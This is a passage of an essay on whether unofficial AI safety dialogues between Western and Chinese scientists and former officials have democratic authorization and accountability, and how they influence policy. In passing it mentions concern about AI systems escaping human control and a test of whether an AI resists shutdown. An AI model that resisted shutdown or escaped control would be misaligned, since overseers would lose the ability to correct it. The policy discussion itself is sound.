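# Democratic accountability of unofficial AI talks between Western and Chinese scientists and former officials

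## How unofficial AI talks with China work

Since 2019, scientists, think-tank researchers, company staff and former officials from the United States and other Western countries have met privately with Chinese counterparts to discuss the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). They have talked about AI in weapons, who should decide on a nuclear launch, and more recently AI-assisted cyberattacks and AI systems that escape human control. Participants either hold no public office or attend in a private capacity. Neither voters nor legislatures choose them for these talks, but some of the ideas they discuss reach governments.

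In a democracy, people who conduct foreign affairs for the public normally have authorization, which is permission given beforehand by the public or by someone it elected. They are also accountable, meaning they must explain their conduct to someone who can judge it and impose a consequence. The usual forms of authorization and accountability are missing when a former defense official meets Chinese professors in Munich. How much that matters depends on what happens at the meeting, since a conversation among specialists needs less permission than a negotiation.

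### The three tracks

Diplomats sort such meetings by who attends. Track one is official diplomacy between serving government representatives. Track two consists of unofficial talks between private individuals, often experts and former officials, who speak for themselves. Track 1.5 talks are also unofficial, but some serving officials attend, usually in a personal capacity.

Track two talks long predate concern about AI. NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) describes a sprawling network of informal meetings, often organized by think tanks or universities, that has supported official contacts for decades on subjects from nuclear disarmament to climate change. Participants try to understand each other and, where they can, agree on recommendations. Governments sometimes use the same meetings as a backchannel for private messages outside official diplomacy.

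Official and unofficial talks are separate on paper, but in practice ideas pass between them. China cut off direct talks between the two militaries in 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Sarah Beran was then the top China official on President Biden's National Security Council. "We floated some ideas in Track Two dialogues," she told NPR, referring to the level at which military contacts might resume and the topics they might cover. Her side then negotiated on those ideas through formal channels, and in 2023 Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to restart the talks. The ideas were the US government's, whoever voiced them, but the government could have disowned the conversation if it had gone badly. By September 2026 Beran was about to become president of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a non-profit organization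 that runs several track two dialogues.

Careers like hers are common. Colin Kahl, who had been an undersecretary of defense in the Biden administration, took over the American delegation to one of the main AI dialogues while Biden was still president. He spoke as a scholar, but his Chinese counterparts could reasonably assume that he still had contacts in the administration.

The definition of track two assumes a sphere of life outside the state, and that sphere is much smaller in China than in the West. China is a party-state, a system in which the Communist Party directs government, universities and institutes, so a professor from a Beijing university is a private person only up to a point.

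Some meetings fit no track. In October 2026 China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, received John L. Thornton, who co-chairs the trustees of the Asia Society, an American non-profit, and the New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported in *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) that Wang called for the two countries to discuss globally applicable rules for AI, and that his guests hoped for closer cooperation on it. Xinhua's paraphrase of the Americans' hopes deserves some caution, but a serving minister was discussing AI rules with two people who represented no government. A meeting's track label is therefore weak evidence of whose ideas are being discussed or where they will go next.

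### One dialogue from start to finish

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing have convened an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. Several participants, including organizers, explained how it works in unusual detail at a public webinar, and Brookings published the transcript as *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025).

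Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua center's deputy director, recalled that her center held a session on AI governance at an international forum in China in July 2019. Afterwards, people from Brookings asked a former Chinese vice foreign minister whether the two institutions could hold a dialogue on AI and national security. The first round took place three months later. Chris Meserole, who did much to set up the dialogue while at Brookings, gave two reasons for it. He feared an arms race in which each country builds military AI because the other does, with no channel through which to explain itself. He also thought that useful norms on nuclear weapons had formed between the two superpowers first and then spread, so a bilateral meeting was the place to begin. These are serious reasons, but they came from a few people at two institutes, who chose the subject and then the delegates. Tsinghua draws on a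 pool of some twenty to thirty experts, not all of whom attend each round, and also convenes them between rounds.

Before they travel, American delegates to track two meetings often ask officials what the government would like to hear about and which subjects to avoid. No rule requires this, but it is customary. Chinese delegates work for institutions under Party direction and find it harder to decline official guidance. Xiao Qian described her group's work as research done ahead of policy, saying that academics and think tanks should go first because the governments might not be ready to discuss the subject directly. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank with its own talks, told NPR that such dialogues cannot work without some support from both governments.

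In the early rounds, each delegation also wrote memos and sent them to the other before the meeting. Meserole thought the best of these set out how each side understood the ways AI systems fail. He argued that if American planners believe the Chinese military does not grasp how unreliable these systems are, they will expect China to rush weapons into service without safeguards, and will feel pressure to cut corners themselves to keep up. Chinese planners may reason the same way about the Americans. A memo that shows real knowledge of the failures weakens this reasoning on both sides, so the talks can help even though they have no power to make decisions and neither side has to concede anything.

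The two teams choose neutral ground for their meetings. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* reports that the ninth round took place in Munich on 18 February 2024. The organizers planned to hold the twelfth alongside the next year's Munich Security Conference, an annual gathering of ministers and generals. During the pandemic the teams met by video, and Meserole considered it lucky that they had already got to know each other in person.

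Delegates speak for themselves and in private. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams agreed at the outset to avoid publicity and published nothing about their dialogue for a few years. Many such meetings use the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but may not reveal who said it. Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology who took part in several track two discussions in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026, told NPR that people speak more candidly this way and feel no need to reach a consensus that would become public. The rule protects participants whose employers or governments might punish them for something they said, but it also prevents outsiders from learning which delegate argued for what.

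Formal statements tend to turn into recitation, so the organizers brought in scenarios. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs wargaming at the Hoover Institution at Stanford, started with short hypothetical cases, including some about the accidental use of an AI-enabled conventional weapon. The first set already included AI and nuclear use. She had wondered whether the group was ready for that, and it was. She wrote the cases so that no reader could tell which country had caused the accident, which kept the discussion on a danger both countries shared. The delegations took turns proposing scenarios, and their choices showed what each side feared most. At in-person meetings they moved on to full games, in which Americans and Chinese played on the same team and worked through how an AI system's mistake might escalate a conventional war. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese cybersecurity scholar who took part,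 recalled that almost everybody kept returning to the need for a human in the loop.

Meserole credited three things with building trust, namely the ground rules, the written exercises, and the dinners and side conversations around the sessions, and admitted that this sounds very basic. Dinners also leave less of a record than any other part of a dialogue.

The two teams had trouble with terminology throughout. American and Chinese experts could agree that "meaningful human control" was desirable but mean different things by it. The Chinese term *anquan* covers both "safety" and "security", which English speakers in AI policy treat as separate subjects. So the teams set up a working group on terminology, which began with six entries, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "lethality". They compared definitions that agencies of the two governments had already published and did not try to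 negotiate common ones. This was a more modest task, and it better suited a group with no mandate. Xiao Qian cited as a precedent the joint glossary of nuclear terms that the five nuclear powers with permanent seats on the UN Security Council published in 2022, after ten years of difficult discussion.

After the talks, delegates debrief officials on what they learned. Beran's account of taking ideas back into formal channels describes this stage from the government's side. Kennedy described the result as a kind of road map, since the talks acquaint policy circles with the other side's red lines and likely reactions. The public hears later, through the readout, which is the account the organizers choose to publish. For the Brookings dialogue, this has meant commentaries, the August 2024 glossary and the webinar. Governments were the dialogue's audience from the start, and its organizers wrote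 that they had worked with discretion partly to help the two governments gain the confidence to deal with each other directly.

### The main channels

Other channels follow the same general pattern but differ in how much they make public. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings of Western and Chinese scientists, is one of the more public. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin began it in October 2023. At the fifth meeting, held over three days in London, participants drafted and signed a consensus statement calling on states to act against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Naming the signatories matters because a statement by famous scientists persuades through their reputations.

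A dialogue on the digital economy combines both habits. The China-U.S. Green Fund convenes it with Beran's National Committee. The sessions are off the record, but the members publish a joint text at the end with a list of delegates. The text from the October 2025 round, National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025), makes specific recommendations to both governments. The participants wanted the two countries to agree not to launch cyberattacks on each other's AI data centers or critical infrastructure. They proposed a high-level dialogue on loss of control over AI, made up of leading laboratories and safety experts and free of "bilateral pressures". They also asked Washington to narrow its controls on chip exports to uses that bear on national security, and to consider easier conference visas for Chinese scholars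 in semiconductors and AI. These last requests go well beyond an exchange of views, because elected politicians have fought hard over export controls and visas.

| Channel | Dates | Organizers | Participants | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on AI and national security | Began October 2019; 11 rounds by January 2025 | Brookings Institution; Center for International Security and Strategy, Tsinghua University | Security and AI experts, former officials | Glossary of AI terms, commentaries |
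| International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) | Oxford, October 2023; Beijing and Venice, 2024; Shanghai, 2025; London, 2026 | Safe AI Forum, with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative as co-host in London | Senior AI scientists, governance experts | Signed public statements |
| Dialogue on the digital economy | Eighth round in Beijing, October 2025 | National Committee on U.S.-China Relations; China-U.S. Green Fund | Former officials, academics, think-tank and industry experts | Joint text with recommendations to both governments |
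| Economic dialogue that includes AI | Active in 2026 | CSIS | Policy specialists | Better knowledge of each side's red lines and decision-making |

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, and INHR, a non-governmental organization, run their own channels. Staff of Western AI companies also met Chinese experts in Geneva in 2023.

### The official record

For most of this period the two governments said little to each other about AI. In November 2023, four years after the Brookings and Tsinghua teams first met, Biden and Xi endorsed an official dialogue. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for the only round held during Biden's presidency. In Lima in November 2024, the two presidents affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Kahl told the webinar that this point of agreement had emerged in the track two discussions and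 that the group was proud to see the presidents endorse it.

The official channel then went quiet. Participants in the digital economy dialogue of October 2025 called official contacts on their subject "inadequate, inconsistent, and politically constrained" and said track two was often the "only functioning venue" for substantive exchange. They had an interest in saying so, since it implied that their own meetings were indispensable, but the record on AI in 2025 supports them fairly well.

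President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first visit by a US president in nine years according to Fudan University (2026). Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that the two countries agreed there to launch a new round of talks on AI safety. Former American officials defended the plan by arguing that talks would give the United States insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. The Chinese side presumably wants the same insight into the United States.

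The new AI talks between China and the United States began in September, during the eighth round of their economic and trade consultations, held in the United States. China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under that mechanism, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reported. Earlier talks in Geneva had taken place under a different US president and through different offices. Xi then made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September, and the two governments announced a standing AI dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, and a communication channel for AI incidents.

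Their accounts of this agreement do not quite match. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said both sides had agreed to use Trump's preferred term for the technology. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had made clear which incidents would call for using the new channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Official (track one) talks, too, can leave the public without clear information, although voters at least know which government to hold responsible.

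According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke on 10 November to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which also convenes the digital economy dialogue. He said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, and that the incident channel would let them alert each other directly.

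Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should start without a human involved. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) covers his remarks at length but mentions no session of the AI dialogue. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted on 28 November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The two presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

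Neither side seems to want the official channel to replace the unofficial ones. Asked in September whether the new dialogue would be enough, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said Beijing would keep in touch through intergovernmental dialogue "and other channels", without saying which (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). The digital economy group had already asked for formal links between its kind of meeting and track one, and for track two to supply a "technical menu" for official negotiators on the next generation of wireless standards. Private citizens who write that menu do part of a diplomat's work without answering to a minister or facing an election, which raises the question of what they owe the public.

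## What democratic authorization requires, and the case that these talks lack it

A participant's obligations to the public depend on what she does at the talks. Someone who offers an opinion owes the public less than someone who makes a promise, and anyone who speaks for another person also owes something to that person. Political theorists distinguish these relations as authorization, accountability and representation. A critic who calls the talks "unaccountable" may mean any of the three.

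### Authorization, accountability and representation

Authorization is permission, given in advance, to act for others. An American ambassador has it because the president nominates her and the Senate confirms her, and voters elected both. Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967), which set the terms of the modern debate, treats authorization as part of what she called formalistic representation. On that view, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* explains, one can assess whether a representative holds her position legitimately but not how well she behaves in it. An incompetent ambassador therefore still has the authorization that a more capable volunteer lacks.

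Accountability comes afterwards, when the person has to explain what she did. The Dutch scholar Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), divides it into seven conditions. There must be a relationship between an actor and a forum, the person or body to whom the actor answers. The actor must be under an obligation, the obligation must be to explain and justify, and it must concern the actor's own conduct. The forum must be able to ask questions and to pass judgement, and the actor must face possible consequences. These can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as a ruined reputation, and the forum need never impose them. But if no consequences are possible, Bovens considers the exchange only a non-committal supply of information.

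Openness alone fails this test because information that anyone may read is not presented to any particular forum. Consultation also fails it because it happens before a decision. For example, organizers of the Brookings and Tsinghua dialogue explained their methods at a public webinar. Outsiders learned a good deal from it, but the organizers chose when to hold it and what to describe, and the audience had no way to act on a bad answer.

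In a parliamentary democracy, voters choose representatives, who hand most executive power to ministers, who hand much of it to civil servants. Each group gets its authority from the one before and answers to it. In the United States, voters choose the president as well as Congress, but a similar chain links them to a US diplomat who meets Chinese officials in Geneva. That chain does not include a professor who meets Chinese professors in Munich.

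The professor may still have people to answer to. *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2005) distinguishes two models of who has the right to hold the powerful to account. In the delegation model, the right belongs to those who handed over the power. In the participation model, it belongs to those whom the power affects. In a national election these are the same people, since voters both entrust the government with its powers and live under its laws. In world politics the two groups differ, because firms, non-governmental organizations and even states hold power that no wider public gave them. Grant and Keohane warn that an observer who looks only for delegated power will overlook these actors.

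Representation is harder to define. Pitkin settled on acting in the interest of the represented, in a way that responds to them. The British theorist Michael Saward objected in *The Representative Claim* (2006) that this takes the represented as given, when would-be representatives always offer their own picture of them. He argued that representation consists of claims, in which a maker presents a person or thing (the subject) to an audience as standing for a picture of some group (the object), which relates to the actual group (the referent). For example, twelve scientists might present themselves to ministers as the voice of world scientific opinion. The object is "world scientific opinion", and the referent is every working scientist in the world, many of whom may disagree with the twelve.

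A representative claim is a statement that one speaks for a group, whether or not the group agreed. Saward thinks such claims are neither good nor bad in principle, and he notes that rock stars make them as well as members of parliament. People can reject a claim and ask what right its maker has to tell them what they want, but a claim can also silence people by speaking in their place. Saward later argued in *Making Representations* that a claim gains some democratic legitimacy when an appropriate constituency accepts it under certain conditions. This is hard to achieve in private talks because ministers hear the claim but the people it describes usually do not, so those people can neither accept nor reject it.

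### Four cases

Four invented cases, in order of increasing seriousness, help to show when a participant needs permission. They differ in whose powers the speaker uses, which is separate from how much influence her words have.

A computer scientist from a Western university might give a paper in Beijing on how to test whether an AI system will resist shutdown. She would need no authorization, because she acts only for herself and commits nobody else to anything. Chinese engineers may adopt her test, and it may do more for public safety than many treaties, but influence alone does not require authorization. She would need it if her paper contained classified results, because the decision to release those belongs to the government.

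At the end of the week she and eleven colleagues, half of them Chinese, sign a joint recommendation that both governments make such tests compulsory. She is still giving an opinion, which the governments may ignore, but the wording matters more than it did in her paper. The signatories need only their own permission to write "We, the undersigned, recommend." If they write "The scientific community has agreed," they claim to speak for people who did not sign. Scientists do not elect a spokesman, so the standing of that claim depends on whether they accept it once they hear of it. Publishing the text with names on it at least lets them object.

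In the third case, a retired defense official is about to attend a dialogue in Singapore. Over lunch, a serving official asks him to mention, as if it were his own idea, that Washington might report serious AI accidents to Beijing within a day if Beijing did the same. An interviewee in *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy*, by the charity Founders Pledge, called this practice a "trial balloon". Diplomats can raise the idea officially if the other side reacts well, and nobody in office is embarrassed if it reacts badly. Sarah Beran recalled doing much the same from the White House in 2022 and 2023.

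The retired official now acts for somebody else, so he needs authorization, and the request over lunch gives him a little. Whether that authorization is democratic depends on whether the official who made the request had the authority to make it. Grant and Keohane describe a trustee version of delegation, in which officeholders may use their own judgment as long as they stay within the office and serve its purposes. A national security adviser who floats a proposal with the president's knowledge clearly meets this standard. An official who does so to undo a president's decision does not, because he is getting around the elected government.

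A messenger who privately carries an official's message may have a stronger claim to democratic authorization than a scientist who speaks only for himself and needs none, but the messenger is far less accountable. The Chinese delegates hear the message as a private opinion, and Congress cannot question the official about a message it does not know he sent. If the messenger garbles it, he cannot be removed from office, because he holds none.

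In the last case, a company's head of policy, an American, tells managers of two Chinese laboratories that her firm will hold back for six months any model able to break into the software of a power grid, if they will do the same. She needs her firm's authority to make this offer. If she has it, she may seem to need nothing more, because a firm is free to delay its own product at any time, for any reason.

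But she has offered a bargain. If the Chinese managers accept, three companies will have set the level of risk for two populations, which people normally expect a law or a treaty to do. Her firm's consent cannot stand in for the public's, because shareholders want profit and, as Grant and Keohane observe, give little sign of objecting when a firm gains at the expense of outsiders. The Chinese laboratories also operate in a party-state, so she may be bargaining with a government without knowing it. She can reply that the delay makes everyone safer, and perhaps it does, but it also gives six months to laboratories in third countries and keeps the model from people who defend power grids. Voters elect people to weigh such trade-offs. She can make the offer on her firm's authority, but the arrangement should wait for the consent of an elected government.

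### The objection

Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) records a conversation between Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman, two former US officials who have spent seven years in the Brookings and Tsinghua dialogue. Hass said that, both in government and since leaving it, he had heard scepticism about whether people outside government could advance these discussions at all. That is a doubt about whether track two talks are useful, and a person who thinks they are very useful can still doubt their right to influence policy. This second doubt is easiest to examine as an argument with numbered premises. The version below is reconstructed from the definitions above, and its wording is not taken from any particular critic.

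1. Choices about risks that a democracy shares with a rival power belong to elected bodies and to the officials who answer to them.
2. Unofficial talks shape those choices.
3. The public can neither choose the participants nor remove them.
4. So the talks lack democratic authority.

Premise 1 holds for binding decisions, since only a government can sign an agreement with China or order a laboratory to wait. It is weaker for AI than for warheads. Edelman pointed out that no state has a monopoly on AI, which private companies invented with a lot of help from universities. Companies therefore already make many of the decisions about its risks, but a legislature that has not yet acted still has the right to act.

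A more awkward difficulty is that premise 1 takes the delegation model for granted. The harm from a dangerous system would cross borders, so on the participation model a Kenyan has as good a claim to a say as an Ohioan, though no elected American body answers to her. Grant and Keohane point out that if being affected were enough to earn a seat, anyone who buys gasoline could join the deliberations of OPEC, the oil producers' cartel. They conclude that there is no global public that could decide who takes part. Without one, elected national bodies are the best available decision-makers, and I think premise 1 survives in that weaker form.

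Premise 2 is a question of evidence, and how far the talks have changed policy needs separate treatment, but their backers intend them to. Founders Pledge, which has funded several of these dialogues, lists raising an issue's prominence among policymakers as one reason to fund them, and its analyst thinks this is the strongest reason. He argues that the talks bypass the expensive, indirect work of advocacy in crowded fields, and that an impressive setting and a select guest list add "an aura of authority and legitimacy". Funders have a motive to believe in what they fund, so this is better evidence of purpose than of effect. Still, anyone who raises money on the ground that a dialogue influences governments cannot easily defend it as only talk.

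Premise 3 is plainly true as a description, since organizers pick the delegates. The political theorist Jane Mansbridge argues, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that people need to monitor and punish a representative less if they choose one who already wants what they want. Her model requires the public, or at least someone on its behalf, to do the choosing, so it doesn't show that careful selection by the two institutes that choose these delegates makes removal unnecessary.

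Chinese participants attend only with the Communist Party's permission, according to Founders Pledge, so a professor from Beijing may well have firmer authorization than an American counterpart. But that authorization does not derive from a competitive election. Authorization makes a person the agent of whoever grants it, and she is the public's agent only if that authority originally comes from voters.

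The conclusion does not follow from the three premises alone. Newspaper editors and bishops also shape public choices, and nobody votes for them. The argument needs a further premise, that the public must be able to select or remove anyone who shapes a choice belonging to elected bodies. As stated, that premise is false, because it would rule out every newspaper column about China. The objection can succeed only if the talks shape choices in some way that columns do not.

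### The reply that advice needs no mandate

Edelman's answer to the sceptics, as Brookings reports it, was that people in track two are not the government and do not pretend to be. They explore ideas about where policies might overlap, not policies themselves. Governments keep "total deniability", meaning they can disown what was said at an unofficial talk, and can take up some of the results or none. On this argument, the advice needs no mandate because the people who have one can reject it. Edelman also recalled from his own time in government that officials need the help, since they cannot sit through hundred-hour dialogues or write fifty-page studies of every question.

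This seems right for the scientist's paper and the joint recommendation. It does not cover the company's offer, because an offer is not advice. Deniability is a large part of the problem with the retired official's message. If Washington can disown the message, voters who dislike it cannot hold Washington responsible for it, and the government has less to explain the more completely it can deny the message.

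Edelman also compared track two with a UN group of governmental experts on cybersecurity in which he took part for years. In both, he said, experts look for common understandings and governments take up the ones they like. The comparison is fair in that respect, but governments nominate the members of such UN groups. When a democracy nominates an expert, someone in its chain of democratic authorization has given permission beforehand, which doesn't happen for track two delegates.

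Grant and Keohane distinguish checks from accountability. A check, such as the president's veto, stops an action before it happens. Accountability, such as impeachment, comes after the action, when somebody judges it and may punish it. A government's freedom to walk away from an idea is a check, and a good one against bad proposals. But it cannot substitute for accountability, and it doesn't help when officials never see a better proposal because nobody at the talks put it forward.

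### Free speech and the comparison with lobbying

Another defense appeals to the participants' rights. Citizens of a democracy may travel, form associations and tell foreigners what they think. Requiring a government license for conversations about AI safety would damage self-government more than unlicensed conversations do, because voters depend on people who can find things out and report them without official permission. This freedom has limits, including the Logan Act, a 1799 US law that bars citizens from unauthorized dealings with foreign governments over disputes with the United States.

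Within those limits, the defense fully covers the paper and the joint recommendation. It covers the retired official less well, because he presents someone else's opinion as his own. It barely covers the company, because its bargain is about conduct. A right to speak to Chinese experts does not include a right to a minister's attention afterwards. Asking a delegate which officials he briefed does not silence him, though forcing him to name everyone at the meeting might deter some people from attending.

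Lobbying is the closest domestic comparison. Lobbyists have no mandate either, and some go much further than a dialogue's delegates do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they have written legislation word for word, including a bill to roll back the US financial reforms of 2010. Some political scientists describe lobbying as a "legislative subsidy", in which lobbyists mostly help legislators who already agree with them by supplying research and drafting that the legislators' own staff have no time for. On this theory, legislators keep the same aims but can pursue more of them. Founders Pledge borrows the idea and calls track two a "diplomatic subsidy", in which outside experts do work that diplomats are too busy or underfunded to do, or that politics forbids them from doing.

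Democracies attach conditions to lobbying, which helps answer the objection that it is selective to demand a mandate from scientists who draft recommendations but not from lobbyists who draft bills. US federal law requires many lobbyists to register and name their clients. Lobbyists also tend to have rivals who argue the opposite case to the same legislators. A dialogue whose organizers choose both the subject and the guests may include no rivals. Founders Pledge admits the risk of elevating one group of experts over the rest of its field, and advises funders to spread their money across different viewpoints. That advice is sensible, but it leaves donors to decide the range of opinion in the talks.

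### How an agenda narrows later choices

The subsidy also fills a gap in the objection by explaining how the talks shape choices in a way that newspaper columns mostly do not. A column argues for something, whereas a dialogue can give an overworked official a finished proposal, with definitions agreed and the Chinese reaction already known. Often the official has no other proposal to compare it with.

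A dialogue can move policy even while everyone stays free to refuse. Suppose a government can require a laboratory to test a powerful model for up to ten weeks before release, and currently requires no testing. With enough staff and time to study the matter, it would choose four weeks. It has neither, and a dialogue presents a detailed plan for seven. If the government minds each week above or below four equally, it prefers the plan, which is three weeks off, to no rule, which is four weeks off. It therefore accepts seven weeks, although it was free to refuse, and ends up three weeks from the policy it would have chosen for itself. The dialogue could have got any figure up to just under eight.

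The result assumes that the government has only one proposal before it and cannot amend it, and either assumption can fail. If a second group proposes five weeks, the government takes that plan and the first group loses its advantage. If an official can cross out "seven" and write "four", the first group never had an advantage. Such a change is easy enough in purely domestic policy, but it is harder when Chinese experts have spent a year warming to seven and the American official would have to start the conversation again. Founders Pledge reports that some practitioners regard official diplomacy as mere "administrative details" by the time unofficial talks have done their work. They may be exaggerating their own importance. Where they are right, though, Edelman's reply is much less reassuring, because a government that handles only the details has let other people settle the main points.

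When the founders of the Brookings and Tsinghua dialogue chose national security as its subject, they also decided, without meaning any harm, what the delegates would not spend their time on. The government regains a little control over the agenda whenever its officials, who answer to the president, advise American delegates before a trip.

Requiring permission in advance would be a poor way to limit this kind of power. Nobody can authorize an idea before someone has had it, and licensing one dialogue would only increase its influence over which proposals reach officials. Competing proposals help more, as do officials with enough time and knowledge to rewrite the proposals they receive. Finding out how badly a government needs such help requires tracing particular ideas from the talks into policy and checking whether officials had alternatives when they adopted them.

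## How unofficial talks influence AI policy

Specialists in unofficial diplomacy call the movement of ideas from unofficial talks into government policy "transfer." Transfer is hard to observe because the sessions are private and officials seldom say where they got an idea. People who say a dialogue influenced policy have usually organized, attended or funded it, while governments prefer to credit their own diplomats. Any assessment of a claim of influence therefore has to consider the claimant's interest in it and what else could have produced the same policy.

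Delegates to unofficial talks can influence AI policy by passing information to officials, putting a subject on the official agenda, drafting a solution that officials adopt, or signing a public statement that pressures governments. The more of the final policy the delegates supply, the more they owe the public an explanation.

### Passing information

Few people involved dispute that information from the talks reaches governments. Organizers told Founders Pledge that each side expects the other to brief its government afterwards, even when no official has attended. One interviewee said that Chinese intelligence collectors attend some of the dialogues in large numbers. A former senior US official interviewed for DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* was content with this, because the Americans want their message to reach Beijing and an intelligence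 report gets it there faster. Delegates also learn things by watching, such as who defers to whom and whether the other side treats its safety-minded scientists with respect.

The most dramatic case concerned a possible war rather than AI. In 2020, part of the Chinese military apparently believed that the United States would attack in the South China Sea before the November election. A former US policymaker who worked at the Defense Department at the time told Founders Pledge that Chinese officials first raised this fear in unofficial talks with American institutions. Word reached Pentagon leaders, who contacted their Chinese counterparts to deny that an attack was planned. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, spoke to General Li Zuocheng by secure video link on 30 October.

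The policymaker is anonymous, so outsiders cannot judge what interest he or she had in the story. Founders Pledge has an obvious interest because it funds such dialogues and cites the episode as an example of what they can do.

After the call became a scandal in 2021, Milley gave Congress a timeline, *General Milley's Engagements with the People's Liberation Army Leaders*. It partly fits the policymaker's story. In August 2020, it records, several Chinese scholars expressed alarm that the Trump administration would provoke a conflict to win the election, though it doesn't specify whether they did so at a dialogue or in print. But the Chinese military was sending formal protests about US activity near China that same month. In September Chinese officers spoke of their leaders' fear of a plot, and state media speculated about an "October surprise". By mid-October the Chinese military was accusing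 the United States of preparing to attack. When Defense Secretary Mark Esper told Milley to contact Li on 22 October, the Pentagon had already heard the warning from several sources. *Milley defends call to 'very nervous' Chinese officials* (Schogol, 2021) reports Milley's testimony that intelligence reports had prompted the call.

The Washington Times (2021) reported that Mike Pompeo, who was secretary of state at the time, and two other senior Trump officials said there had been no sign of a war scare. It added that Beijing has long used talk of an American attack to sway American decision-makers. But an unnamed military source in South China Morning Post's *China feared US was trying to provoke a reaction* said the Chinese military really had been worried. If the fear was propaganda, American delegates who relayed it in good faith were helping to spread it and had no good way of knowing.

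Unofficial talks most likely brought the Pentagon a message that it would have received later anyway. According to the policymaker, Chinese officials used the scholars to send it. The decision to respond belonged to Esper, a Senate-confirmed cabinet member.

### Ideas that officials float

In Sarah Beran's account of how military talks resumed in 2023, the ideas came from Washington, and the White House tried them out in track two meetings. She had something to gain from telling this story, as the incoming head of an organization that convenes such meetings. But her testimony is better than most because she was in government at the time, knew what her own side did with the answers, and made fairly modest claims for the talks.

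She could not know whether Beijing would have accepted the same ideas from an ambassador. Both governments had other reasons to restart talks. The Biden administration had been calling for open channels since the spring of 2023, and a meeting between the presidents was approaching. *China and U.S. appear to restart military talks despite disputes over Taiwan* (Fortune, 2023), an Associated Press report of 26 October, three weeks before that meeting, reported that dialogue between the two militaries already seemed to be resuming. Defense officials later met at the Pentagon for policy talks that the two countries had last held in September 2021. The unofficial talks may have shown both sides how to reopen an old forum with less risk of a public refusal.

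Here an elected government was using the talks. Beran worked for the president, and the delegates who carried her ideas were doing his administration a favor, so any complaint about the ideas themselves belongs with the administration.

Other meetings are harder to classify. Before the May 2024 talks in Thailand that DefenseScoop covered, the American team met officials from the Pentagon's policy and emerging-technology offices, and it planned to meet them again afterwards. The trip resembled Beran's case if those officials gave the team ideas to float, but if they only listened, the team was offering its own advice.

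### Putting AI on the agenda

A participant in the Thailand talks told DefenseScoop that without track two, AI would probably not have been among the seven things the presidents agreed on near San Francisco in November 2023, when they endorsed an official AI dialogue. The participant said the subject is so complicated that officials on both sides had to become comfortable with it before they would recommend it to their leaders.

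The mechanism is believable, but the claim comes from someone who had spent years on the talks and who spoke anonymously. Presidents who wanted an easy subject for a summit also did not need a dialogue to think of AI in nuclear command. Dong Ting of Tsinghua University, who joined the terminology group of the Brookings dialogue in September 2023, recalled that AI had become a buzzword and that everyone in international security was discussing its risks. In Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023), Joe Wang, a former State Department and National Security Council staff member, predicted that any agreement with Beijing would be "low-hanging fruit". He and other experts thought nuclear command was the ideal candidate, because even the craziest dictator could probably agree to keep AI out of it.

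The talks had a better chance of setting the agenda in their first years. Colin Kahl pointed out that they began during the first Trump administration, before AI was a fashionable topic. Founders Pledge suggests one way the talks might have influenced the Chinese side. If American experts keep arriving with long reports on AI misuse and the Chinese arrive with nothing, the Chinese may start their own research to avoid embarrassment. Tsinghua convenes a pool of experts between rounds, which is consistent with this explanation, though it may have wanted such a pool anyway.

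Getting a subject onto the agenda did not guarantee a useful official meeting. The Brookings dialogue had held nine rounds by the time officials met in Geneva in May 2024. Ryan Hass, who takes part in the dialogue, said on a Brookings podcast that the Geneva meeting was "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different expectations of what they would discuss and achieve. His account deserves weight because he had no reason to understate his own dialogue's influence. Either too little of what the experts had learned about each other's priorities reached the officials in Geneva, or the officials did not use it.

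### Drafting solutions

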